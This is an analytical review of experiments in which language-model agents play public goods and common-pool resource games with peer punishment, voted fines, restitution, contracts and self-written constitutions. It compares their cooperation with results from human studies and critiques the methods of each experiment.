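Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran seven agents for 15 rounds. The agents could not talk, and the program renumbered them every round, so none could track a repeat offender. Each agent saw its own last five rounds, including the reasons it had given for its decisions, and anonymous data on the other agents. The researchers set no goal in the prompts but asked agents to "reason deeply about the best strategy" when choosing a group.

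The researchers tested four conventional models and three OpenAI "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They ran one of these, o3-mini, at three levels of effort. A free rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Runs | Chose sanctioning group (%) | Mean contribution | Free riders (%) | Punishments per reward | Mean earnings per round |
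|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 7 | 92.9 (last round) | 18.3 (sanctioning group only) | not reported | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 99.6 | 18.7 | 0 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 58.9 | 14.9 | 0 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 98.5 | 14.3 | 0 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 97.5 | 13.7 | 0 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 70.5 | 12.6 | 29.5 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
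| o3-mini, medium effort | 5 | 100 | 11.1 | 0 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 5 | 42.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 1 | 47.6 | 9.2 | 51.4 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 69.3 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort these results into four patterns. The four conventional models became more cooperative over time. The o1-mini agents contributed less and less and left the sanctioning group. At low and medium effort, o3-mini agents mostly stayed at a fixed contribution, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened around them. The last pattern, swinging between full contribution and none, describes o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, so it rests on two runs in total. (One run of o1-preview cost $55, against 28 cents for Llama.)

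Llama agents favored the sanctioning group from the start, perhaps because of what they had learned in training. The 2006 experiment is well known, and Llama's training text quite possibly included descriptions of how it ended. Similar information affected people in Gürerk's study, where those who learned how earlier groups had fared were less reluctant to join the punishment-only group.

The agents also had to give reasons, which GPT-4o sorted into 15 categories. When deciding what to contribute, agents in the cooperative pattern cited the benefits of cooperation 92% of the time, compared with 28% for the o1-mini pattern. Agents in the o1-mini pattern proposed to free ride in 28% of their explanations and appealed to game-theoretic equilibrium in 36%. When choosing a group, agents in the o1-mini pattern often mentioned avoiding risk (37%) or complexity (27%), which the cooperative agents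 hardly ever did.

These explanations are weak evidence about what drove the decisions. For example, an o1-preview agent announced near the end of its run that it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10. The explanations also don't divide neatly into generous and selfish ones, because agents in both patterns cited maximising their own payoff in about 94% of their group choices. One Llama agent contributed all 20 tokens to increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This reasoning is wrong for a single round with seven members, since the agent got back less than a quarter of a token for each token it gave. The agent also wrote that a large contribution might attract rewards. Still, some of the cooperation among conventional models may come from failing to notice that free riding earns more.

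### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate where conventional models succeed. The gap in their data is large, and for o1-mini it remained after several changes to the game. When they raised the multiplier to 2.5, which should make contributing more attractive, o1-mini agents contributed only 1.4 tokens. Rewriting the prompt as a story about a community project cut o1-mini's free riding from 69% to 46%, but they ran each variation only once, so we can't tell whether that difference is real.

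The comparison with people makes the reasoning models look worse than they should. The human average of 18.3 tokens covers only people who were in the sanctioning group at the time, and the 92.9% comes from the last of 30 rounds. The models' figures average everyone in both groups over just 15 rounds. Gürerk's punishment-only experiment is a closer match. Over its first 15 rounds, people in both groups together contributed 10.9 tokens on average. Some reasoning models averaged more than that and some less, while all the conventional models averaged more. The conventional models may therefore be the unusual ones, because they cooperated from the start without having to learn to. However, the human groups' contributions were rising and reached 18.1 tokens in the second half of the game, whereas o1-mini's were falling.

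It is also unclear whether reasoning causes the difference. At higher reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more on average (9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens) but earned less. In the single high-effort run, agents earned an average of 37 tokens, less than the 40 they would have earned by never contributing. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the conventional ones in more than their reasoning. Since the agents in a run react to each other, each run counts as one observation, which leaves at most five per model.

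All of these models date from 2024 or January 2025. Later tests suggest that calling reasoning models "free riders" understates how much they respond to the situation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, and found that they gave more weight to whether their counterpart was cooperating than non-reasoning models did. In a harmony game, where cooperating is also the best choice for oneself, the reasoning models cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not fully grasp the task.

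Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably produce cooperation either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested several models without explicit reasoning on four social dilemmas. In one game, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 99% to 25% as the length of the history it saw grew from 1 to 80. In another, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 99% of the time with a history length of 3 and never with a length of 5.

Reasoning plausibly makes agents better at working out what benefits them. This would fit both their better results in the fishery, where over-fishing can hurt the agent that does it, and their free riding here, where an agent gains from free riding in any single round. But none of these later tests offered agents a sanctioning group, so they don't show whether current reasoning models would join one.

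### Does the sanctioning group make a difference?

The threat of punishment probably isn't why some models contribute. GPT-4o-mini agents chose the sanction-free group 41% of the time and never free rode, so they kept contributing even where nobody could punish them. Llama agents nearly always joined the sanctioning group, but the strength of the threat seemed not to matter to them. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut the damage from a punishment token from 3 to 1, Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens, and when they tripled the punisher's fee, it contributed 18.5. Each change was tested in a single run, and no run removed the sanctions altogether.

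The models that did free ride look more like people. o1-mini free rode in 69% of its contributions and chose the sanction-free group 72% of the time. These figures were 51% and 52% for o1-preview, and both were 29.5% in the high-effort o3-mini run. These averages can't prove that the free riding happened outside the sanctioning group, but the transcripts suggest it did. One o1-preview agent contributed all 20 tokens in some of its rounds in the sanctioning group and nothing in several rounds outside it, explaining that the sanction-free group had no way to enforce cooperation.

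This still doesn't show that sanctions cause the contributions, because an agent that has already decided to free ride has good reason to pick the group where nobody can punish it. Assigning agents to groups at random would separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of which agents choose each group.

Punishment can also drive agents out. In round 1, one o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens, which it said was about what the others gave. The other members punished it so heavily that it ended the round with a loss of about 10.7 tokens. It left, began free riding, and in round 6 still cited that loss as a reason to stay away. If this was typical, misdirected punishment and calculation both partly explain o1-mini's low contributions.

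The cooperative models' low ratios don't show that they rarely punished, because a group can punish a fair amount and still have a low ratio if it hands out rewards freely. The earnings formula gives a rough check. GPT-4o's contributions should have brought in 48.2 tokens per agent and it earned 48.1, so its agents punished almost nobody. Llama's should have brought in 51.2, but it earned 46.8. If punishment accounts for the whole gap, each Llama agent handed out about one punishment token per round, nearly half the rate in the first round of the 2006 experiment. GPT-4o agents contributed five tokens fewer than Llama agents but earned more.

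That punishment is hard to justify as discipline, since no Llama agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer in any of the five runs. For the same reason, the rewards may have done little to keep contributions up. Gürerk's reward-only groups contained plenty of free riders, and rewards failed to get them to cooperate. Nobody put a determined free rider into the Llama or GPT-4o groups, so we don't know whether their members would have punished it, or whether their cooperation would have lasted if they hadn't.

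## Group votes on penalties, restitution and contracts

The sanctions described so far all depend on individuals choosing to pay for them. An individual can leave the cost to someone else, punish the wrong player, or punish a player whom others are already punishing. With a formal sanction, the group or an official decides on the penalty instead, everyone shares the cost of the system, and the program deducts the penalty. The group can vote on a general rule in advance, such as a fine on every token withheld, or on a single case afterwards, such as whether one agent must give back its catch.

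### What a fine does to the payoffs

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, ran a public goods game in which people could vote for a fine. Five players receive 20 tokens each, and the experimenter doubles the pot, so each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If the group adopts the fine, each player pays a fixed fee $F$ per round to run the system and loses $s$ tokens for every token kept:

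$$\text{payoff}_i = (1 - s)(20 - c_i) + 0.4\sum_{j=1}^{5} c_j - F$$

With a fine of $s$ per kept token, a player earns $1 - s$ from each token kept and 0.4 from each token contributed, so the fine deters a selfish player only if $s$ is above 0.6. Markussen and colleagues tested a deterrent fine of 0.8 and a weaker one of 0.4, under which a selfish player still earns more by free riding. The fee was either 2 or 8 tokens, which is 10% or 40% of the 20 tokens each player gains when a group moves from no contributions to full ones.

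Under the deterrent fine, selfish players contribute everything, and each ends the round with 38 tokens at the low fee or 32 at the high fee. Without a fine they contribute nothing and end with 20, so they should vote for the deterrent fine at either fee. They should vote against the weaker fine, because they would still free ride and would end with only 10 tokens at the low fee or 4 at the high fee.

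Theory does not predict that peer punishment will work among selfish players, because none of them would pay to punish in the last round, and so the threat fails in earlier rounds too. A formal fine still works in the last round because everyone has already paid the fee and the program collects the fine.

### How people vote

In the experiment, groups played four rounds without sanctions and then voted before each of six further four-round phases. Each vote offered two of three options: the formal fine, peer punishment, or no sanctions. Most groups adopted the fine when it was cheap to implement and large enough to deter free riding. When it was expensive to implement, most preferred peer punishment, even if the fine would have deterred free riding. The cost of implementing the fine influenced votes at least as much as its size did.

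This preference departs from the standard theory but can make sense, because a group that expects its members to contribute and to punish free riders anyway can get much of the benefit without paying the fee. Experience also affected how people voted. People who had been punished for contributing were more likely to choose the formal fine over peer punishment. Those who had punished contributors were less likely to vote for either kind of sanction when the alternative was no sanctions.

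Markussen and colleagues also found that peer punishment and the weaker fine seemed to work better when a group had voted for them than when the experimenter assigned them. This may be because voting for a rule makes people more willing to cooperate under it, or because groups that vote for sanctions contain more cooperative people.

### Separating the vote from the voters

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart. They had 276 Brown University undergraduates play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with partners drawn at random each round. If both partners cooperate, each earns 50 points, and if both defect, each earns 40. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 60 and leaves the cooperator with 10. After ten rounds, the students voted on a 12-point fine for defecting against a cooperator, which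 would cut the defector's payoff from 60 to 48.

The computer then decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it did not count them, it decided at random whether to impose the fine. Everyone learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had counted. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether their group's vote or the computer had imposed the fine. The table gives the share who cooperated in the next round.

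| How the person voted | Group voted the fine in | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| Everyone | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of the vote, because groups that adopted the fine contained more people who wanted it. The top row avoids this problem and still has a gap of 24 percentage points, which is clearly significant even though the two cells contain only 55 and 33 people. Among those who had voted against the fine, how their group came to have it made no difference in that round.

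Overall, cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 4 of those points to differences between the voters, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it.

The payoffs are identical however the fine is adopted, but deciding together may have made people more confident that their partners would cooperate, by making cooperation the obvious thing to expect. They needed to be very confident. Even with the fine, cooperating earns more than defecting only if the partner cooperates more than about 94% of the time, because someone who cooperates alone earns just 10 points. At the 72% rate that followed a successful vote, a defector could expect about 46 points and a cooperator about 39. Dal Bó and colleagues report that the effect of voting does not come from what the result reveals about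 how other members voted.

A follow-up paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the effect in the same data with a different statistical method. It found no such effect in a new experiment where people's pay for a task didn't depend on anyone else's effort. This null result fits the idea that voting helps people coordinate, but can't establish it alone. It also suggests that people don't obey a rule more readily just because they voted on it.

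People don't reliably vote for useful rules, either. In the 2010 experiment, 47% voted against the fine, although cooperation had fallen to about 7% by then. In a later review of experiments on democratic institutions, Dal Bó presents evidence that support for efficient rules may depend on how well voters understand their situation. This is also a concern for language models, because many of them failed to work out a sustainable catch.

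### Talk and sanctions on a commons

Groups can make commitments by talking as well as by voting. Political theorists have often assumed that people can't keep promises to restrain themselves unless an outside authority enforces them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* by letting groups that shared a common-pool resource talk, sanction one another, or do both. Markussen and colleagues cite the results as evidence that communication is a highly effective way to coordinate peer sanctions and makes them much more efficient.

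In a later experiment, reported in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource, whether or not people could also make informal agreements. The agreements worked significantly better, and punishment was unnecessary. The two experiments differ on whether sanctions add anything once people can talk, but both support letting people talk. However, an agreement depends on members who care about keeping it, and a group of language-model agents can include one that doesn't.

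### A vote that puts the fish back

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, added a greedy outsider to a group of agents sharing a fishery. One such agent emptied the lake within two to three rounds, despite social pressure from the others. In another version, the agents could vote to sanction an agent, and if a majority agreed, the program immediately returned that agent's catch to the lake. Results were 2.7 to 4.3 times better with the vote than without it, across four model families and eight random seeds (repetitions that start from different random numbers). Expelling the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well.

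GovSim's growth rule may explain this. If the lake holds 100 tons, four agents take 10 each and the outsider takes 40, the remaining 20 tons double to 40.

- If the group returns the outsider's catch before the fish breed, the lake holds 60 tons and refills to 100.
- If the fish go back after breeding, the lake holds only 80.
- If the group ejects the outsider but lets it keep its catch, the lake holds 40. The remaining four then have to cut their catches from 10 tons to 5 just to stop it shrinking further.

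If the outsider had taken 60 tons, the lake would be empty and ejecting the outsider would protect nothing. Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups also showed this weakness of late punishment. Immediate restitution avoids it by undoing the harvest.

Restitution also works without the outsider changing its behavior. A fine works by changing what an agent wants to do next, so it may have no effect on an agent told to take as much as possible. Returning the catch protects the lake even if that agent tries again every month. The other agents only have to notice who over-fished and vote to return the catch, which the program then does. Identifying a single blatant over-fisher is probably easy. It would be much harder if several agents each took slightly too much, and the vote would be useless if most of the agents were over-fishing.

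Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. The paper treats this as a sign of social responsiveness. It also argues that the formal vote works because it doesn't rely on such responsiveness, which seems right. It is less clear which agents were being responsive. If the outsider ran on the same model as the others, as is usual in GovSim, talk may have worked both because these models are persuasive and because they are easily persuaded.

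Ejection is used more harshly when the lake can't feed everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* held a ballot on a law that permanently removes one named agent.

### A voted norm with no automatic penalty

In the restitution experiment, the program carries out the majority's decision. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested a vote in which agents adopt a norm for the whole group, but the program doesn't check whether anyone follows it.

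Each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish on a scale from 0 to 1. Its catch is its effort multiplied by the current stock and a fixed efficiency. It also has to eat a fixed amount, and it starves if its savings run out, so a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much. The prompts contain no payoff table or explanation of how harvests affect later stocks, so agents have to learn this from experience. Gupta and colleagues left this information out to make it harder for models to repeat a strategy memorised from descriptions of similar games.

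After the harvest, agents see how a few randomly chosen peers behaved and how well they did. They can imitate the successful ones and pay to punish any of them. Each agent then proposes a short norm in plain language, the group votes on the proposals, and everyone receives the winning text. The agents themselves judge who has broken the norm and enforce it by punishing one another.

The researchers gave each agent either an altruistic starting norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one. They ran seven models for up to 50 rounds, with ten runs per condition, and ended a run when the stock collapsed or one agent starved.

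When the fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted significantly longer than all the others and often reached the 50-round limit. They raised or lowered their norm as they learned how the stock responded. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups mostly kept their cautious early norms and failed around round 30. Among smaller models, groups that started selfish often did better, because altruistic ones sometimes fished too little and starved. When the fish grew back slowly, the larger models did better with altruistic starting norms, while the smaller ones collapsed early either way. Only one pair of models differed significantly in that setting, so the evidence for ranking them is weak.

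Gupta and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B with the vote, the imitation or both removed. Groups survived for an average of 16.2 rounds with neither, 17.6 with only imitation and 27.1 with only the vote. The average across all four versions was 21, which implies about 23 rounds for groups with both, assuming equal numbers of runs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the vote, and adding imitation to it may have shortened survival.

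Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents in selfish groups imitate whoever is currently profiting from over-fishing. Groups with selfish starting norms lasted 38.2 rounds on average when they could vote but not imitate. However, the significance test appears to compare these groups with all the vote-only groups, when the relevant comparison is with selfish groups that could both vote and imitate.

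The benefit also depended heavily on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, about as long as the average group with neither mechanism, while groups using the other two models averaged 32.3. Gupta and colleagues think that a shared norm is enough for models that reason at length, but that GPT-4o also needs information about how its peers are faring. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on only three models.

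It is also uncertain how the vote helps. Every version of the language-model experiment allowed punishment. The researchers switched it off only in a separate simulation with simple rule-following agents, where the stock then ran down faster. So punishers may have used the winning norm to decide whom to target, or the norm may just have given everyone the same idea of how much to fish, like the stated limit that helped agents in GovSim. Having the experimenter announce the norm that a previous group voted for would show whether voting itself adds anything for language models, as it did for Dal Bó and colleagues' students.

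### Contracts and mediators

Agents can also change the payoffs by making a deal. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting six models to cooperate, including contracts that the agents wrote themselves. It used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a pricing game in which sellers gain by undercutting each other, and a trust game in which one player decides how much to invest with another. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own points.

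A contract here is a schedule of payments between players that depends on what each of them does. Each agent drafts one, then votes for every draft it approves of. The program picks the draft with the most approvals and asks each agent to accept or reject it. If the contract takes effect, the program makes the payments.

A contract can remove the incentive to free-ride in a public goods game. With three players and a multiplier of 1.5, each contributed point returns half a point to its owner, so withholding it gains 0.5. If a contract requires a player to pay 0.3 to each of the other two for every point withheld, withholding a point costs 0.6, and every player does better by contributing, whatever the others do. The payments also stay within the group and compensate the players whom the free rider harmed, whereas peer punishment destroys tokens.

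A mediator instead plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. For example, it might contribute for all three players if they all delegate, but withhold contributions for those who delegated if anyone stays out. Nobody can exploit the players who delegate, and an agent that stays out loses the benefits of cooperation. The agents propose and vote on mediators in the same way as contracts.

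Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements with two that need no vote, repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players meet every round and remember the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees its partner's recent record. The table scales earnings so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

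| Arrangement | Mixed group of six models | After less successful models lose ground |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not applicable |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not applicable |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. This switching removes the little cooperation there was when no arrangement is in place, but it favors models that cooperate when there is repetition, a mediator or a contract. Willis and colleagues found that a similar process destroyed cooperation in large groups. However, their agents could not make agreements, and CoopEval's games have at most three players.

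The ranking of the middle rows is less certain than it looks from the figures. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, and repetition has a margin of 0.14 either way, so contracts may not be much better than repetition, though they are clearly better than no arrangement. This is an empirical finding, because the theory doesn't predict which arrangement will do best. The researchers prove that full cooperation can be stable under contracts and mediators, and also under repetition and the fuller kind of reputation if the game is likely enough to continue. But a group in which everyone rejects the contract and defects is also stable.

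The row with no arrangement is also evidence on whether reasoning makes models selfish. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned off and the non-reasoning Qwen3-30B defected about as consistently as the reasoning models, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. CoopEval's prompts told models to maximise points, unlike those of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. That instruction may have removed the gap they found between reasoning and non-reasoning models, or newer models may differ from older ones for other reasons.

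The agents were good at drafting contracts for the simpler games. In the public goods game, 94% of drafts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, and 81% did so in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the figure was 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 50% and 67% for the other models. For most combinations of game and arrangement, at least one draft was approved unanimously 70% to 90% of the time, and agents accepted the winning contract even more often. A group often needed only one competent drafter. Mediators did worse in mixed groups partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

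Some models benefited more from contracts than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 on average, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, so it lost points when it met models that occasionally defected. A model can score above 1 by defecting against a cooperator or by receiving payments that favor it, and the averages don't show which happened.

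Agents could not break a contract, either. They could refuse to sign, or defect and pay, but the program always collected the money. The high scores are therefore good evidence that models can design and accept terms that make cooperation profitable, but they don't show whether models would keep a promise they could break. The agents' explanations fit this reading, since they mostly cited their own payoffs and strategic equilibrium when they cooperated. Experiments in which agents vote for a tax rule and can then evade it are a better test of whether they keep promises.

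The models did worst with reputation, which depends on goodwill towards strangers. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. If the partner had defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an older experiment on a somewhat different trust game, in which people tended to give more when kindness passed between strangers than when the same two people repaid each other.

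## Constitutions written in words

When a CoopEval contract called for a payment, the program made it. A constitution written in ordinary language usually has no program to enforce it. Agents propose rules, vote on them, and then read the adopted text in their prompts before each decision. If a rule fines free riders 5% of their tokens, they lose the tokens only if the simulation deducts them. Often it doesn't, and the agents decide whether to comply.

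### From blank page to adopted rule

In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six agents wrote their own constitutions. All the agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

Each group starts with a blank constitution. Every ten rounds, the program shows each agent the current constitution, a summary of how the group is doing and the agent's own contributions. Each agent can then propose up to two amendments, each adding, modifying or repealing a rule. A proposal contains the exact guidance that agents would read and a reason it would improve results. All agents vote, and a proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against. The program then pastes the adopted rules into every agent's prompt as "behavioral guidelines". The researchers call this deliberation, but they switched off the debate stage, so the agents proposed and voted without discussion.

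Other experiments start with a written constitution that agents can amend. *Emergence World* (2026) gives its simulated town one with five articles, and Project Sid, a 2024 Minecraft simulation, gives its agents one that includes a tax.

A rule in a prompt differs somewhat from a law that a citizen reads, because developers train language models to follow instructions and an adopted rule appears in the same prompt as the experimenter's instructions. So when agents obey a written rule, they may be respecting the group's decision or just following their prompt.

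### Searching for a better text

Researchers can search for a constitution that gets good results and impose it on the agents, instead of letting them write their own. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, using a gridworld, a simulated world of 36 squares on which six agents gather wood, stone and gems. The agents form two teams of three, each with a building project to supply. An agent sees only the squares around it and takes one action per turn, such as moving, depositing a resource, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns, a program called the Overseer removes the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two agents are left after 40 turns.

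The search maximises a single number, the stability score:

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

Here $P$ is productivity (the average progress on the two projects), $V$ is the share of agents still alive at the end, and $C$ is conflict (the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1). Since $V$ can't exceed a third, the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search started with a constitution that told agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and look after themselves. This constitution scored 0. At each step, the program picked an existing constitution, usually one of the better ones, and gave it to GPT-OSS-120B along with its score, productivity and conflict rate. The model wrote a revised version, which the program scored by running two simulated games.

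A search like this can easily get stuck on a mediocre text. To make that less likely, Kumar and colleagues kept three populations of ten constitutions each and copied the best fifth of each population to the next one every five steps. The program also grouped the texts by their number of rules and their score, and kept the best one in each group (a technique called MAP-Elites). This preserves a variety of texts to revise, including some that score poorly so far.

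Scores reached 0.10 after the first step, 0.52 after 18 and 0.58 after 23. The last increase came with a rule called "Deposit First", which requires an agent carrying a resource its team needs to deposit it before doing anything else. The final constitution has seven rules in a strict order of priority and averaged 0.556 over ten games. Three rules based on the slogan "helpful, harmless, honest" averaged 0.249, and a constitution that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in one attempt averaged 0.332.

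Most of the difference came from talking less. Agents under the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules spent 62% of their actions on messages and gifts, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules. Kumar and colleagues conclude that agents with predictable habits don't need to communicate. This may be true, but each agent had only one action per turn, so an agent that sent a message couldn't work that turn. Staying quiet would be a much smaller advantage in a game where messages didn't use up an action.

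The comparison with Claude is also uneven. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game and includes neither the score nor an instruction to write a constitution that maximises it. Claude also got one attempt, while the search used about 180 simulations. Even so, the search's results varied. Three searches with a single population ended at 0.36, 0.54 and 0.26, and in the worst of them agents broadcast messages every turn. Two searches with three populations reached 0.58 and 0.53.

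### Deliberated rules against evolved ones

In May 2026, Niranjani and colleagues compared three conditions: no constitution, a constitution that the agents wrote themselves, and one that a search had produced beforehand. They used the gridworld, a public goods game and a trading game, with ten runs per condition in each.

The gridworld now lasted 80 turns, and none of the agents survived to the end, so the score depended only on productivity and conflict. Groups with evolved rules averaged 0.458, deliberating groups 0.319 and groups with no rules 0.257. Groups with evolved rules brought the projects to 92% completion with no attacks or thefts. Deliberating groups reached 70%, with an average of 1.6 attacks or thefts per run, though half of those happened in a single run. Groups with no rules reached 62%, with an average of 2.7. The deliberating groups' advantage over them was not statistically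 significant. In the trading game, where agents swap goods to meet private goals, all three conditions scored between 0.42 and 0.44.

The gridworld result partly repeats the earlier study. Niranjani and colleagues say that both methods began with a blank constitution, but the seven evolved rules they print match those from February almost word for word, and the February search began with the sabotage text.

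In the public goods game, six players receive 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds, and the pot is worth 1.5 times what they put in. A player can also spend up to 3 tokens a round on punishment, and each token spent takes 3 from the target. Every ten rounds, the Overseer removes the player with the least accumulated wealth. Productivity is the players' average wealth as a share of what full contribution would earn over 40 rounds. Conflict is the share of all tokens spent on punishment.

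The search produced three rules for this game:

- Contribute all 10 tokens every round.
- Spend one token to punish a player who gave less than 10 in the previous round, but never more than one token per round.
- Announce each round that you will contribute 10.

Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier but kept the evolved rules. At 1.0, contributing leaves the group's total wealth unchanged. At 0.75, the group loses a quarter of every token contributed, so it does best if nobody contributes.

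The table gives the scores from this test, with estimates of what the agents did. The paper lists conflict as zero in every public goods run, but this doesn't fit its scores. Two of the six players always survive, so without conflict the score would be exactly $0.5P + 0.1$. Groups without evolved rules consistently score lower than this. The amount of punishment can be estimated from the shortfall, and the players' contributions can then be estimated from their remaining wealth.

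| | No rules | Deliberated rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, multiplier 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Score, multiplier 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Score, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| Estimated contribution out of 10, multiplier 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| Estimated contribution out of 10, multiplier 0.75 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Estimated punishment tokens per run, multiplier 1.5 | 55 | 20 | 3 |
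| Estimated punishment tokens per run, multiplier 1.0 | 58 | 11 | 0 |
| Estimated punishment tokens per run, multiplier 0.75 | 72 | 16 | 1 |

The estimates can be checked against the group's wealth. At a multiplier of 1.0, only punishment can reduce that wealth, and each punishment token destroys four tokens of it. The missing wealth works out to 58 and 11 tokens per run, which matches the figures from the scores.

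At the original multiplier, the evolved rules almost eliminated free riding. Deliberated rules helped too, although nothing enforced them. Contributions rose from about 1.4 tokens to 3.4, and punishment fell by more than half. Without any rules, agents punished one another so much that they scored slightly below the 0.35 they would have scored if nobody had contributed or punished.

The evolved rules go from best to worst when the multiplier falls from 1.5 to 0.75, because they tell agents to contribute 10 tokens whatever the multiplier is. Their score hardly changes, because the researchers' productivity measure always uses full contribution as the benchmark and so gives it about 0.475. But each player's income halves from 15 tokens a round to 7.5, when it could keep 10 by contributing nothing. The search used only a multiplier of 1.5, so it did not favor rules that adjust contributions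 to the multiplier.

The estimates suggest that deliberating groups did better at 0.75 because they lost far less by punishing one another than agents with no rules did. Niranjani and colleagues say instead that the deliberating groups' rules tracked the incentives, but those groups contributed about 3.5 tokens whether contributing created wealth or destroyed it. The agents with no rules did adjust, cutting their contributions to almost nothing when contributing destroyed wealth.

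The comparison also gave the search several advantages. Its prompt explained the game, listed every action with its price and stated the formula for the score. The prompt for proposing amendments included none of this and asked only for rules that would improve results and balance survival with productivity. Deliberating groups also seem to have played the first ten rounds with no rules. About a third of all decisions in a run fall in those rounds, because nobody has been eliminated yet. Finally, the researchers picked the evolved text that scored best on the same ten random seeds they used for the comparison. This choice probably matters little in the public goods game, where the evolved groups' scores were nearly identical. Still, only the search was given the scoring formula, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether groups can govern themselves well.

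### Did the groups refuse to punish their own?

Niranjani and colleagues report that no deliberating group proposed peer punishment in thirty runs, while the search found it. They think self-governing groups are reluctant to adopt sanctions against their own members, and that this reluctance explains much of the gap in scores.

The count is weak evidence. It comes from a keyword search of the rules that groups adopted, so it would miss a punishment rule that an agent proposed and the others voted down. Only the public goods game had an action for punishing another player, which leaves ten relevant runs. The gridworld had attacks, which a rule could have turned into a deterrent, but the trading game had nothing comparable. None of the ten groups adopted a punishment rule, but the true share of groups that would adopt one could still be as high as a quarter. The test with different multipliers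 included 30 more deliberating groups in the public goods game, but the researchers didn't classify their rules.

By the paper's own classification, 29 of the 30 groups adopted some kind of penalty. One gridworld group wrote that the Overseer would automatically cut the resource share of any agent that contributed too little, but the Overseer could only remove the lowest contributor. The best-scoring group in the public goods game required players to contribute between 1% and 10% of their wealth, with automatic corrections for anyone outside that range, but nothing made these corrections.

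Models make similar omissions when they draft constitutions that nobody will test. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had six model families write 40 constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents, with one model playing all the characters in each assembly. The texts contain 86 clauses on terminating an agent, but only 18 specify who may do it. Another 27 require due process or adjudication without naming anyone to provide it. Ricaud and Galushko caution that their debate format may have left little room for such details. Still, models probably learn the wording of laws from their training text more readily than the arrangements that make laws work.

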